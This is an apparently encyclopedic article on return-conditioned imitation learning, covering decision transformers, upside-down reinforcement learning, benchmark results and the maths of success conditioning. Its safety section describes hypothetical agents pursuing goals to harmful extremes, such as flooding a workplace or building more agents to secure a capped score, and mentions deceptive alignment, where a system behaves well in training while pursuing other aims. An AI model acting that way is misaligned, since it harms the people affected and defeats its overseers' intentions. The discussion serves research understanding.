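# Return-conditioned imitation and reward maximization

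## Imitation, reward and the worry about extreme outcomes

Return conditioning is a method for training software to make a series of decisions, for example in a game or on a robot. It uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict an answer. Engineers train the model on recorded behaviour to predict each action from the situation at the time and the total reward that followed. To use the model, they specify a high total reward and carry out the actions it predicts. Versions of the method have had several names since 2019, including upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer.

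*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested return-conditioned imitation on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The data were 500,000 recorded steps of play, one per cent of the steps another program had played while learning the game. The model learned to predict the recorded moves, with the total score as one of its inputs. The researchers then set that total to 90, about the highest in the data, and let the model play. It averaged 76.9 points. A network of the same design, trained on the same moves without the totals, averaged 40.9, and the reference score for a professional player is 30.

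Each average comes from three training runs, which varied a lot (the reported spreads are 27.3 and 17.3 points). The 76.9 average and the requested 90 are probably on different scales, so 76.9 shouldn't be read as just short of the target. In Qbert, another of the games, the target was 2,500, which Chen and colleagues give as roughly five times the highest total in the data. Plain imitation averaged 2,464 there. If both figures were on one scale, imitation would have scored nearly five times the highest total in the data it copied, which makes little sense. The model given the high target averaged 2,216, so the target brought no gain in Qbert either.

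Still, the Breakout result is odd enough to need explaining. The researchers trained the model to predict moves, not to score points, yet when they asked for a near-record game, it played much better than its twin.

### Trajectories, policies and returns

At each step of a game, the program faces a *state* (in Breakout, the recent screen images), takes an *action* (such as moving the paddle left) and receives a *reward*, a number such as the points for a broken brick. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards in one episode, such as a single game. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, so a game in which the player breaks three one-point bricks has a return of 3. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end, so in the same game it is 2 after the first brick breaks. Many textbooks use a discount factor to make later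 rewards count for less, but Chen and colleagues use the plain sum. The *target return* is the total that a user tells the model to assume.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might move left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 when the ball is in a certain place. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded data, and it may be a mixture of several policies. The Breakout data came from a mixture because the recorded program was still learning and its policy kept changing.

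Environments differ in how much an action determines what happens next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a grid of cells to reach a charging station. The robot receives a reward of 10 for arriving, loses 1 for every ordinary step and loses 5 for hitting a wall. If the command "right" always moves the robot one cell to the right, the environment is *deterministic*. In a slippery version, the command works with probability 0.8, and the robot slides up or down instead with probability 0.1 each. That environment is *stochastic*, because the same action in the same state can lead to different results.

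The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return after taking it in a given state and then following a given policy. If the robot is in the cell just left of the charger, and would collect 6 on average by following its policy from either of the cells it might slide into, then the Q-value of "right" on the slippery grid is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1 + 6) = 9. On the deterministic grid it is 10. One recorded attempt on the slippery grid might have a return of 10 and another a return of 3, whereas the Q-value averages over all the ways the attempt could go.

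### What an imitator copies and what a maximizer picks

Supervised training of this kind works by driving down the *log loss*. For each recorded action, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that action:

loss = −log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the model's probability for action a in state s. A recorded move to which the model gave probability 0.8 costs 0.22 in natural logarithms. One to which it gave 0.1 costs 2.30.

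A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the recorded player in some state went left 70 times in a hundred and right 30 times, a model with the same 70/30 split has an average loss of 0.61. A 50/50 split gives 0.69. Putting 99 per cent on left gives 1.39, because the loss is very large every time the record shows a move to the right.

That calculation doesn't use rewards. Suppose the episode ends after this one move, and that left has a Q-value of 2 and right a Q-value of 5. The best possible imitator still goes left 70 per cent of the time and gets an average reward of 2.9, while a reward maximizer always goes right and gets 5. If the recorded player had gone right only once in a thousand games, the imitator would have done the same, but a maximizer that knew the Q-values would still have gone right every time. Bista describes the difference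 in terms of the feedback the learner gets. In supervised learning the examples come with the correct answer, whereas in reinforcement learning (the general name for learning to get reward) the learner finds out how good an action was only after taking it, sometimes long after.

Plain imitation therefore performs about as well as the player whose games were recorded. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) wanted to keep supervised learning without needing near-expert data. They started from the idea that a mediocre trajectory is a correct example of how to get a mediocre return. If the model receives the return as an input alongside the state, every trajectory is a correct example for its own return, and engineers can train on all of them.

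The loss is the same as before, and so is the kind of solution it favours. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best predictor reproduces the frequencies of actions among recorded steps that share both a state and a return:

P(action | state, return)

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this distribution the return-conditioned behaviour policy. A perfect predictor with a target of 90 imitates the play in the recorded games that scored 90, without comparing Q-values.

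### Edge instantiation

A common worry about reward maximization is that the maximum may lie at an extreme. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that for most goals anyone might formally write down, the highest-scoring option will be a "weird extreme" from a human point of view. The title is his term for satisfying a stated goal through an extreme case that the people who set it did not intend.

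In Yudkowsky's sorcerer's apprentice example, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets in mind, and gives it a score that rises with the amount of water inside. Four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. The obvious repair is to cap the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But an agent that maximizes its expected score can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building more agents to keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong, so it builds them. A target return resembles the capped score because it specifies an amount rather than as much as possible. The example suggests that a cap gives little protection if some part of the system still maximizes expected score.

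Yudkowsky explains this with a general point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that optimizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, a score that counts only water doesn't include whether the floor stays dry. All of this is a theoretical argument about maxima, with no experiments to support it, and Yudkowsky presents it as a hypothesis about very capable agents. He expects the problem to be much milder in weaker agents, which search a smaller range of options.

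Imitation seems to escape the problem because it involves no search for a maximum. If the recorded apprentices poured four buckets and stopped, a good imitator is very unlikely to cause a flood, however well flooding would score. The LessWrong post *safety considerations for online generative modeling* similarly argues that if people never knock over vases in the training data, a model of that data is unlikely to do so either, whatever the objective. An objection on the same page is that imitators drift. A small error brings the system closer to the vase than any human went, and its behaviour may go badly wrong there because the data contain no examples of that situation.

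Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2022) formalized the hopeful intuition in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts with no knowledge and can ask the demonstrator what to do, which it does less often over time. They show that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting has an upper bound. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, including Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about deceptive alignment, that a system might behave well in training while pursuing something else. Cohen and Hutter say that most of the six depend on a story about a subroutine inside the imitator, so the disagreement in those cases is about whether a very good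 imitator would continue to only imitate.

Return conditioning creates a different problem, even if the imitation is flawless. The safety arguments depend on the model behaving as its demonstrators usually did, but conditioning on a high return selects behaviour that was unusual among them. Suppose that one apprentice in ten thousand flooded the workplace, and that the recorded reward measured the amount of water. A plain imitator would repeat the accident about once in ten thousand tries. But if the user asks for the highest return in the data, only the flood fits, so a faithful imitator will try to flood the workplace every time.

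### Does asking for a high return make a maximizer?

The example does not settle how close a model trained by log loss generally comes to being a reward maximizer when a user asks it for a high return. A full maximizer would put all its probability on the actions with the highest Q-value in every state it met. A return-conditioned model could fall well short of that and remain a fairly tame imitator. It could also fall short and still be dangerous, if the target return picked out the same freak outcomes that a maximizer would have found. Or the request could push it hard towards something other than expected reward, in which case it would be neither tame nor good at obtaining reward.

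Researchers have described these systems very differently. Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote in their abstract that the decision transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions". Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) considered it unclear how this kind of imitation related to reward maximization, and found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that existing methods can fail to improve on the policy that supplied the data. The LessWrong post on generative modelling describes a trade-off in which agents that model data should be safer than other reinforcement learners but less capable. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies success conditioning, a version that replaces the numerical return with a yes-or-no outcome.

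At least three things could go wrong when a user asks for a high return. First, some recorded trajectories did well by chance, and a model that imitates them may "count on luck", as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) puts it, where a more reliable choice was available. Second, the target may lie far above any return in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a request to extrapolate into a region where the training objective doesn't constrain behaviour. Third, the recorded reward may differ from what the designers wanted. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that such a mismatch can lead a reward-seeking system to very bad outcomes even if it occurs only rarely.

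## How return-conditioned models are trained and used

Return conditioning starts from ordinary trajectories, made by players or programs that had no target return in mind. Engineers add the labels afterwards, from the rewards that actually followed. Most versions share this procedure:

1. Label every recorded step with its return-to-go.
2. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the label, by driving down the log loss.
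3. Choose a target return for a new episode.
4. Give the model the current state and the target, and carry out the action it predicts.
5. Subtract the reward received from the target, and go back to step 4 until the episode ends.

Bista's charging robot makes a small example. Suppose that the grid is deterministic and that the robot starts in cell A, with cells B and C to its right and the charger just beyond C. One recorded attempt took four steps:

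| Step | Cell | Action | Reward | Return-to-go (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | right | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | B | up, into a wall | −5 | 4 |
| 3 | B | right | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | C | right, to the charger | 10 | 10 |

The robot was in cell B twice and moved differently each time. A plain imitator trained only on this attempt would drive into the wall half the time it was in B. Adding the label as a second input distinguishes the two cases, because 4 is paired with "up" and 9 with "right".

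Suppose that a user sets a target of 8, the return for going straight to the charger. Cell A appears in the data only with the label 3, but "right" is the only action recorded there, so the model would probably predict it for 8 as well. The move gives a reward of −1, and subtracting that from 8 raises the target to 9. In cell B, the data labels "right" with 9, so the model predicts "right". The robot loses another point, the target becomes 10, and the model predicts "right" again in cell C. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, which brings the target to 0. The robot has earned 8, although the model learned from a single attempt that earned 3. With a target of 3, the robot would have repeated that attempt, including the bump.

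The target rose on the way because steps on this grid have negative rewards. In Breakout no reward is negative, so the target never rises. Negative rewards can also raise the target above any achievable return. If the robot hit the wall while its target was 9, the new target would be 14, more than the reward for reaching the charger. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) met this problem in a spacecraft-landing game in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, and capped the target at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

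Many robots need a number as output, such as the force on a joint, instead of a choice from a list. For that case *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the loss as a squared error:

loss = (a − π(s, r))²

where a is the recorded action and π(s, r) is the model's prediction from the state s and the label r. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing log loss for a model whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. The drawback is that the best prediction is then an average. If half the drivers with a given return swerved left round an obstacle and half swerved right, the average goes straight into it.

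### Commands of return and horizon

Schmidhuber set out the principles of upside-down reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and Srivastava's group built working agents for a companion paper. Many reinforcement learning methods train a model to predict a return from a state and an action. The upside-down method is so named because it swaps the return and the action, training a model to predict an action from a state and a return.

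In Srivastava and colleagues' version, a command specifies a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to get it. The horizon helps distinguish between actions that lead to the same return. In their toy environment, one action from the starting state earns 2 points and leads to a step that loses 1, while another earns 1 point and ends the episode. Both routes have a return of 1, but a command for 1 point in one step picks out the second action, and a command for 1 point in two steps picks out the first.

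In an environment this small, the model could be a table of action frequencies for each state and command. In larger environments most combinations never occur in the data, so the researchers train a neural network to generalize to them. Their example is an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

Getting a network to use the command was difficult. When Srivastava and colleagues fed the command in as an extra input alongside the state, results varied so much between runs that they struggled to find good settings. Designs in which the command multiplies signals inside the network worked better, because the command then has a stronger effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues also found that multiplying worked better than supplying the command as an extra input. One plausible reason for the difficulty is that the state alone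 often predicts the recorded action fairly well, so training can lower the loss substantially without using the command.

The agents collected their own data as they learned, and researchers compared them with established methods on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. The agents did better than both of the methods they were compared with at dodging fireballs in a first-person game. They solved the spacecraft task but did worse than one of the two other methods, and they were much slower than the others at balancing a double pendulum. The researchers also gave a trained spacecraft agent a range of commands, and the returns it obtained correlated with the requested returns at about 0.98. Some other agents failed to produce very low returns on command, perhaps because the later part of training used mostly high-scoring episodes.

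Srivastava and colleagues state that the method does not formally maximize expected return. They consider an agent successful if it correctly follows a wide variety of commands. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes setting the reward to the maximum "to obtain the best action", which assumes that following the highest command is the same as acting optimally.

### Mediocre examples and better-than-usual actions

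Kumar and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2019 from their idea about mediocre trajectories. They tested two kinds of label. The first is the return-to-go, with later rewards discounted. Unlike most versions, this one draws a target at the start of an episode and doesn't reduce it as the model earns rewards. If an episode has a fixed number of points to win, the target could far exceed the points left near the end.

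The second label is the *advantage*, which is the return-to-go minus an estimate of the usual return from that state. If the robot in cell B usually goes on to collect 9, an attempt that collects 9 from there gets an advantage of 0, and one that collects 4 gets −5. This distinguishes good actions from good positions, but it requires a second model to estimate the usual return, so training is less simple than pure supervised learning.

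In the main comparison by Kumar's group, the advantage version did substantially better than the return version on all four tasks. The group also trained both versions on fixed data from a partly trained policy. The return version did about as well as plain imitation, while the advantage version beat the policy that had produced the data. The group concluded that their approach still fell short of the best reinforcement learning methods.

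The variants differ mainly in the command. In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) note that an empty command gives plain imitation, a return alone gives reward-conditioned policies, and a return with a horizon gives the original upside-down method. They used one network design with the same training settings on five kinds of learning problem, including imitation and learning from fixed data, and it learned in all five. They tested it only on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and say that specialized methods may do better.

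### The decision transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which predict each item of a sequence from the items before it. Chen and colleagues turned trajectories into such sequences by writing each step as three items, or *tokens*: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The robot's attempt becomes 3, A, right; 4, B, up; 9, B, right; 10, C, right. The model predicts each action from the tokens up to and including the current state.

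A small learned layer converts every token into a list of numbers of the same length, and another list, shared by the three tokens of each step, marks the time step. For games, an image-processing network handles the screen first. The model uses a limited history of 30 steps in Breakout and 50 in Pong. After every step of play, the program adds the new state and the reduced target to the sequence. Training the model to predict states and returns as well didn't improve its play.

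Their main rival was conservative Q-learning, or CQL, a *value-based* method. Such methods estimate Q-values by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. With fixed data, the method may badly overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the data, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will then pick that action. CQL guards against this by deliberately keeping its estimates low. According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), CQL had the best results on most benchmarks for learning from fixed data at the time. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer doesn't need this safeguard because it never optimizes against a learned estimate.

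The Atari tests included the Breakout and Qbert runs already described. With scores rescaled so that a professional player gets 100 and random play gets 0, the averages were:

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

In Breakout, the decision transformer beat CQL by less than the reported spread between its three runs (97.5). It scored far below CQL in Qbert, and every method scored far below human level in Seaquest.

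The Gym tests used simulated robots that learn to run or hop. The data came from policies of different quality, some about a third as good as an expert. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain imitation. The CQL figures came from the original CQL paper.

Key-to-Door tests whether a model can connect an action with a reward that comes much later. The agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, and the decision transformer then succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, against 13.3 per cent for CQL and 1.6 per cent for plain imitation. The labels explain much of the difference, because the step that picks up the key in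 a successful episode already has the label 1, whereas a value-based method has to pass the key's value back step by step through the empty room. Plain imitation of only the successful episodes did as well as the decision transformer, at 95.1 per cent.

Delayed rewards had a similar effect in Gym. When the researchers moved all the reward in one hopping-robot dataset to the last step, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's barely changed (107.6 to 107.3). Srivastava and colleagues had already found that upside-down agents kept much of their performance under delayed rewards, while the established methods became unstable, slowed down or failed.

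### How much the transformer contributes

In *RvS* (2021), short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", their name for the family, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues asked which parts of these systems were necessary. They replaced the transformer with a plain network of two hidden layers. Its only inputs were the current state and a label, the average future reward per step, which is a rescaled return-to-go.

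Across twelve Gym datasets, plain imitation averaged 39.6, the small network 54.7 and the decision transformer 57.0. Adding the return label raised the average by about 15 points, and using the transformer raised it by about 2 more. The small network received its label as an ordinary extra input, which had worked badly for Srivastava's group. Emmons's team used wide layers and tuned them carefully. They suggest that a return-conditioned network needs the extra capacity because it has to represent the poor policies in the data as well as the good ones. Their network also learned from fixed data, which may have made training steadier.

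They didn't test Atari, and their results don't extend to it. Chen and colleagues had cut the decision transformer's history to a single step, and its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. The reduced Breakout score was well below the 138.9 for plain imitation with a full history, so in that game the model needed both the target and the history. Chen's group suggests that earlier steps help the model identify which of the many recorded policies was playing.

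A simpler alternative to labeling trajectories with their returns is to discard the low-return ones. Emmons and colleagues imitated only the tenth of the Gym trajectories with the highest returns and scored 56.2, about the same as conditioning on return. Chen and colleagues scored only 28.5 with the same method in Breakout, probably because a tenth of an already small dataset was too little to learn from. Return labels seem to help most when data are scarce, since the model can learn how the ball and paddle behave from poor games while copying the moves from good ones.

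One of the Gym experiments shows this selection directly. The training data for a walking robot mixed medium and expert trajectories. When the target return rose from 100 to 110, the actual return rose from about 70 to about 105. At every target, the robot walked either like the medium policy or like the expert. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the model was in effect copying a subset of the demonstrations.

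The type of label could affect performance far more than the type of network. Emmons's team trained a simulated robot arm on human demonstrations of kitchen chores, such as opening a microwave. A network conditioned on return scored 1.0 out of 100, while plain imitation scored 51.5. The same kind of network scored 54.0 when it was conditioned on the finished state of the kitchen instead, but designers can use that label only if they know what the reward is for. The team also found that models with almost identical loss on held-out kitchen data could differ in return by a factor of up to 1.4, so lower prediction error did not reliably indicate better performance.

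The comparison with value-based learning also changed when Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on corrected versions of the Gym datasets. CQL averaged 63.0 over the twelve datasets, ahead of both the decision transformer and the small network. On the nine datasets that Chen's group had used, the new CQL scores average 80.6 and the decision transformer's 74.7, which reverses the original order. CQL's advantage was clearest on data from random policies (10.1 against 3.9), though all the scores there were very low. Such rankings depend a good deal on who ran the rival method. On a set of maze tasks, CQL's published average was 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 when they tried to reproduce it on a slightly different version of the data.

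### Recent versions

Some form of return conditioning is now a standard topic. Bista's 2026 textbook lists sequence modelling, the approach behind the decision transformer, among the major families of deep reinforcement learning, alongside value-based methods. Research on the original idea, upside-down reinforcement learning, has also continued.

Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025), in *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, trained a model that takes a desired return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which then plays the episode. The training data are earlier policies, each stored with the return it obtained, and the loss is the squared error between the generated weights and the stored ones. The return label therefore describes a whole policy rather than the rest of one episode.

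Averaging could be a problem here, as it is for the drivers and their obstacle. If two very different policies earned the same return, a policy with the average of their weights might earn a very different one. Di Ventura and colleagues report that this rarely happened in training. They suspect that the first policies steer the generator towards one region of possible weights, where later policies stay fairly similar.

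They tested the generator on three simulated control tasks, with 20 runs of each. On the hopping robot it reached an average return of 2,070, matching a more complicated generator that uses a second network to evaluate its policies. On a swimming robot it reached 300, compared with 320 for the other generator, and on a pendulum it reached the maximum of 1,000 but took longer. The returns it produced closely matched the commanded returns, including some that were not in its training data.

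The value-based method in these tests was DDPG, which dates from 2015. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues had already named a newer method, soft actor-critic, as one of the best, so a good result against DDPG is little evidence of how return conditioning compares with the strongest value-based methods of 2025. The Gym comparisons from 2021 are also too old to settle this, but they show that return conditioning could come close to value-based learning when the data contained good behaviour and fell behind when the data were random.

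## What asking for a high return does to behaviour

The usual explanation for the Breakout result is that the optimization happens in the request and not in the training. As an argument, it runs:

1. Log loss has no preference for reward.
2. With enough data, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the true frequency of each action for every state and return.
3. The user decides which return the model assumes, and sets it high.

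In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues sum the log loss over every recorded step and use the return only as an input alongside the state. A step from a trajectory with a return of 0 counts as much as a step from one with a return of 100. Replacing each return value with its own arbitrary code word would not change the lowest achievable loss.

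The lowest loss requires a good match at every return, so a single network learns a range of policies, from hopeless to excellent, and the target return determines which one it follows. The returns of Srivastava's spacecraft agent, for example, rose and fell with the commands. A model can therefore be harmless at a moderate target and extreme at a high one, so tests at the moderate target are weak evidence about its behaviour at the high one.

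The supervised training doesn't itself optimize for reward, but optimization can happen before and after it. The Breakout data contained good games because the program that played them was learning to score. A user who tries several targets and keeps the one that works best is also optimizing a little.

### The formula for the new behaviour

How far a request changes behaviour follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the behaviour policy visits some state many times. It takes action a in a fraction P(a | s) of those visits, and the target return follows in a fraction P(target | s, a) of the visits where it took a. Multiplying the two gives the fraction of all visits that have both the action and the target return. Dividing by the fraction that have the target return at all gives the frequency of the action among them:

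P(a | s, target) = P(a | s) × P(target | s, a) / P(target | s)

The new probability of an action is its old probability times a factor, which is above 1 if the target return follows that action more often than it follows the behaviour policy's choices in general. The factor's denominator, P(target | s), is the *return coverage*, the probability that the behaviour policy produces the target return from state s.

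Conditioning on a target return gives zero probability to any action that never led to that return, even if the behaviour policy took it often. Actions that the behaviour policy never took also stay at zero, however good they would have been.

Consider a deterministic environment in which the episode ends after one action. The behaviour policy takes action A 90 per cent of the time, B 9 per cent and C 1 per cent.

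| Action | Behaviour probability | Return | Probability with target 1 | With target 5 | With target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a target of 10, the coverage is 0.01, because only C gives that return. The new probability of C is 0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1, so the return-conditioned model takes C every time and gets 10, as a reward maximizer would. A plain imitator of the same data would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.45. The return-conditioned model chooses C by imitating the one per cent of episodes that match its target, without comparing the three returns and picking the largest as a maximizer does.

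That one per cent carries very little weight in training. A model could learn the labels 1 and 5 perfectly but ignore the label 10, responding to it with the overall frequencies of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. Its loss on each episode with a return of 10 would be −log 0.01 = 4.61. Averaged over the whole dataset, this comes to 0.046, compared with 0.358 for a model that ignores all the labels. Despite this low average loss, the model would get an average return of only 1.45 when asked for 10.

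### Episodes with several steps

In a longer episode, P(target | s, a) also depends on what happens after the action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that exact return conditioning still recovers the optimal policy if the environment is deterministic, the target equals the best achievable return and the behaviour policy has some chance of producing that return. Under these conditions, the model only takes actions from which at least one recorded continuation reached the target, so the target stays within reach after every step.

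In general, however, the formula evaluates an action as if the old policy would make all later choices. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates the resulting problem with a mountain race. A runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one path leads quickly to the finish and the other leads into a chasm. In the forest, both paths lead slowly to the finish. A fast finish always counts as a success, a slow one counts with probability 3/4, and a fall never counts.

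Suppose the recorded runner chose at random at every fork. It succeeded half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, for an overall rate of 0.625. A model conditioned on success therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6. On the ridge, the model never takes the path into the chasm, because no recorded run that took it succeeded. The model would therefore always succeed on the ridge, yet it takes the forest more often. Its success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, which is higher than the recorded runner's 0.625 but lower than the 1 it would reach by always taking the ridge.

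Karwowski and Douglas call this *incoherence*, and point out that more accurate prediction doesn't remove it. In 140 small, randomly generated environments, they found that incoherence tended to be higher where the actions that look best under random play are not the best ones overall. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4. They did not test decision transformers or other large sequence models.

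A numerical target can remove the problem in the mountain race. If the data recorded a fast finish as a return of 1 and a slow finish as 0.75, a request for 1 would make the runner take the ridge every time, because no forest run had that return. The wording of the request can therefore determine whether the same recorded runs lead to a modest improvement or to the behaviour of a maximizer.

### Success rates as Q-values

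If the outcome is simply success or failure, the formula has a close connection with ordinary reinforcement learning. Define a reward that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward after taking an action is then the probability of success after taking it, so P(success | s, a) is a Q-value. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the equivalent result for outcomes such as reaching a goal at some point in the future, with later arrivals counting for less. The formula becomes

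new probability = behaviour probability × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where V(s) is the average Q-value over the behaviour policy's own choices, which here is its overall chance of success from that state.

The set of successful attempts already weights each action by how often it succeeded, so the model doesn't need to estimate Q-values. Suppose the behaviour policy tried two actions 100 times each, and the first succeeded 50 times and the second 10 times. The set then contains 50 examples of the first action and 10 of the second, and a model that imitates it will choose the first action five times as often.

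Eysenbach and colleagues show that outcome-conditioned imitation can exactly reproduce the loss used in *reward-weighted regression*, a method from 2007. In that method, a model learns to predict all the recorded actions, but training multiplies the log loss on each action by its Q-value. To reproduce this loss, they label each state a success with a probability equal to its reward, and a failure otherwise. One form of outcome-conditioned imitation is therefore a reinforcement learning algorithm from over a decade earlier, although many people had presented such imitation as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

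The weighting can only help, as long as the model is exact and the outcome stays the same. Under the new policy, the average Q-value is the behaviour policy's average of Q² divided by its average of Q. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the result is never below the old average, and the two are equal only if every action has the same Q-value. (Training on attempts at several different goals can undo the gain, as Eysenbach and colleagues also show.)

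The Q-values here are those of the behaviour policy, and weighting actions by them changes the policy much less than always picking the action with the highest Q-value. In the three-action example, weighting each action by its return gives A a probability of 0.62, B 0.31 and C 0.07. The average return rises from 1.45 to 2.86, still far below 10. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun apply the same weighting to rewards of any size that arrive throughout an episode, but in that setting the new policy no longer comes from conditioning on an event.

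Requesting a return of 10 also weights actions by a Q-value, but for a different reward, which is 1 if the return is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. A trajectory with a return of 11 would count as a failure. Under this reward, A and B have a value of 0 and C has a value of 1, so C gets all the probability. Describing return conditioning as reward-weighted imitation is therefore accurate but can mislead, because the reward is for matching the target return, and the amount of original reward matters only through the user's choice of target.

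### The optimization problem behind success conditioning

Weighting by Q-values improves a policy without making it optimal. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo shows what it does optimize by proving that success conditioning exactly solves a *trust-region* problem.

A trust-region method looks for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. The distance is limited because the estimate comes from the old policy's experience and becomes unreliable for very different behaviour. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as TRPO and PPO work on this principle, and their users choose the limit.

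In Russo's theorem, the measure of movement is the *chi-squared distance*. At a single state it is

χ² = Σ π₀(a) × (π(a) / π₀(a) − 1)²

where π₀ is the behaviour policy, π is the new policy and the sum runs over the actions. Moving from a 50/50 split to a 60/40 split gives 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × (−0.2)² = 0.04.

The size of the limit depends on a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*. This is the variance of the Q-values at a state, over actions drawn from the behaviour policy, divided by the square of their mean. Action-influence is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if every action has the same chance of success. It is large if the chance of success is low on average but depends heavily on the action.

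By the theorem, the success-conditioned policy has the largest estimated improvement of all policies whose chi-squared distance from the behaviour policy is at most the action-influence. The distance and the action-influence are both totals over states, with more weight on states that successful trajectories visit often. A policy's estimated improvement is the sum of the advantages, Q(s, a) − V(s), of its actions at the states that the behaviour policy visited.

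The proof starts from the formula with Q-values. Dividing it by the behaviour probability and subtracting 1 gives

π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / V(s)

The left side is the relative change in an action's probability, and the right side is the action's relative advantage. Squaring both sides and averaging over the behaviour policy's choices gives the chi-squared distance, which measures the policy change, on the left and the action-influence on the right, so the two are equal at every state. A similar calculation shows that the relative improvement, which is the new policy's average advantage divided by V(s), is equal to both.

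The optimality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a policy's relative improvement is at most the square root of the product of its chi-squared distance and the action-influence. Within the limit, that product is at most the action-influence squared, so the improvement is at most the action-influence, and success conditioning reaches this maximum.

The improvement in this identity comes from changing the policy at one step and following the old policy afterwards. The true improvement is at least as large. At the start of the mountain race, the Q-values are 0.5 and 0.75, so the action-influence is 0.04 and the predicted gain is 4 per cent. The actual success rate rises by 36 per cent, from 0.625 to 0.85, mostly because the new runner also avoids the chasm.

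Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options, called arms. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. After success conditioning, the policy picks each arm with probability equal to that arm's success rate, 0.495 for arm 1 and 0.505 for arm 2. The new success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always choosing arm 2 would gain 0.005, so success conditioning achieves 1 per cent of the possible gain. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which equals the relative gain, 0.00005 / 0.5.

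The maximizer always chooses arm 2, while the success-conditioned imitator chooses each arm almost half the time. Both arms produce successes at nearly the same rate, so a faithful imitator of successes has to copy both. This holds even with unlimited data, when it would be easy to tell which arm is better.

The identity also suggests a way to check for improvement without running the new policy and scoring the results. Engineers can compare the two models' probabilities at states in the successful trajectories they already have. If the probabilities have barely changed, the improvement is small too. Russo leaves open how well this check works in realistic training, where the conditioning is only approximate.

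### How conservative is the step?

Russo calls success conditioning a "conservative" way to improve a policy, and writes that the exact version "cannot degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". He argues that when it fails, it does so by barely changing the policy, as with the two arms. Brun and Sun similarly suggest that the slowness of repeated success conditioning is an advantage, because it avoids drastic changes in the distribution of actions.

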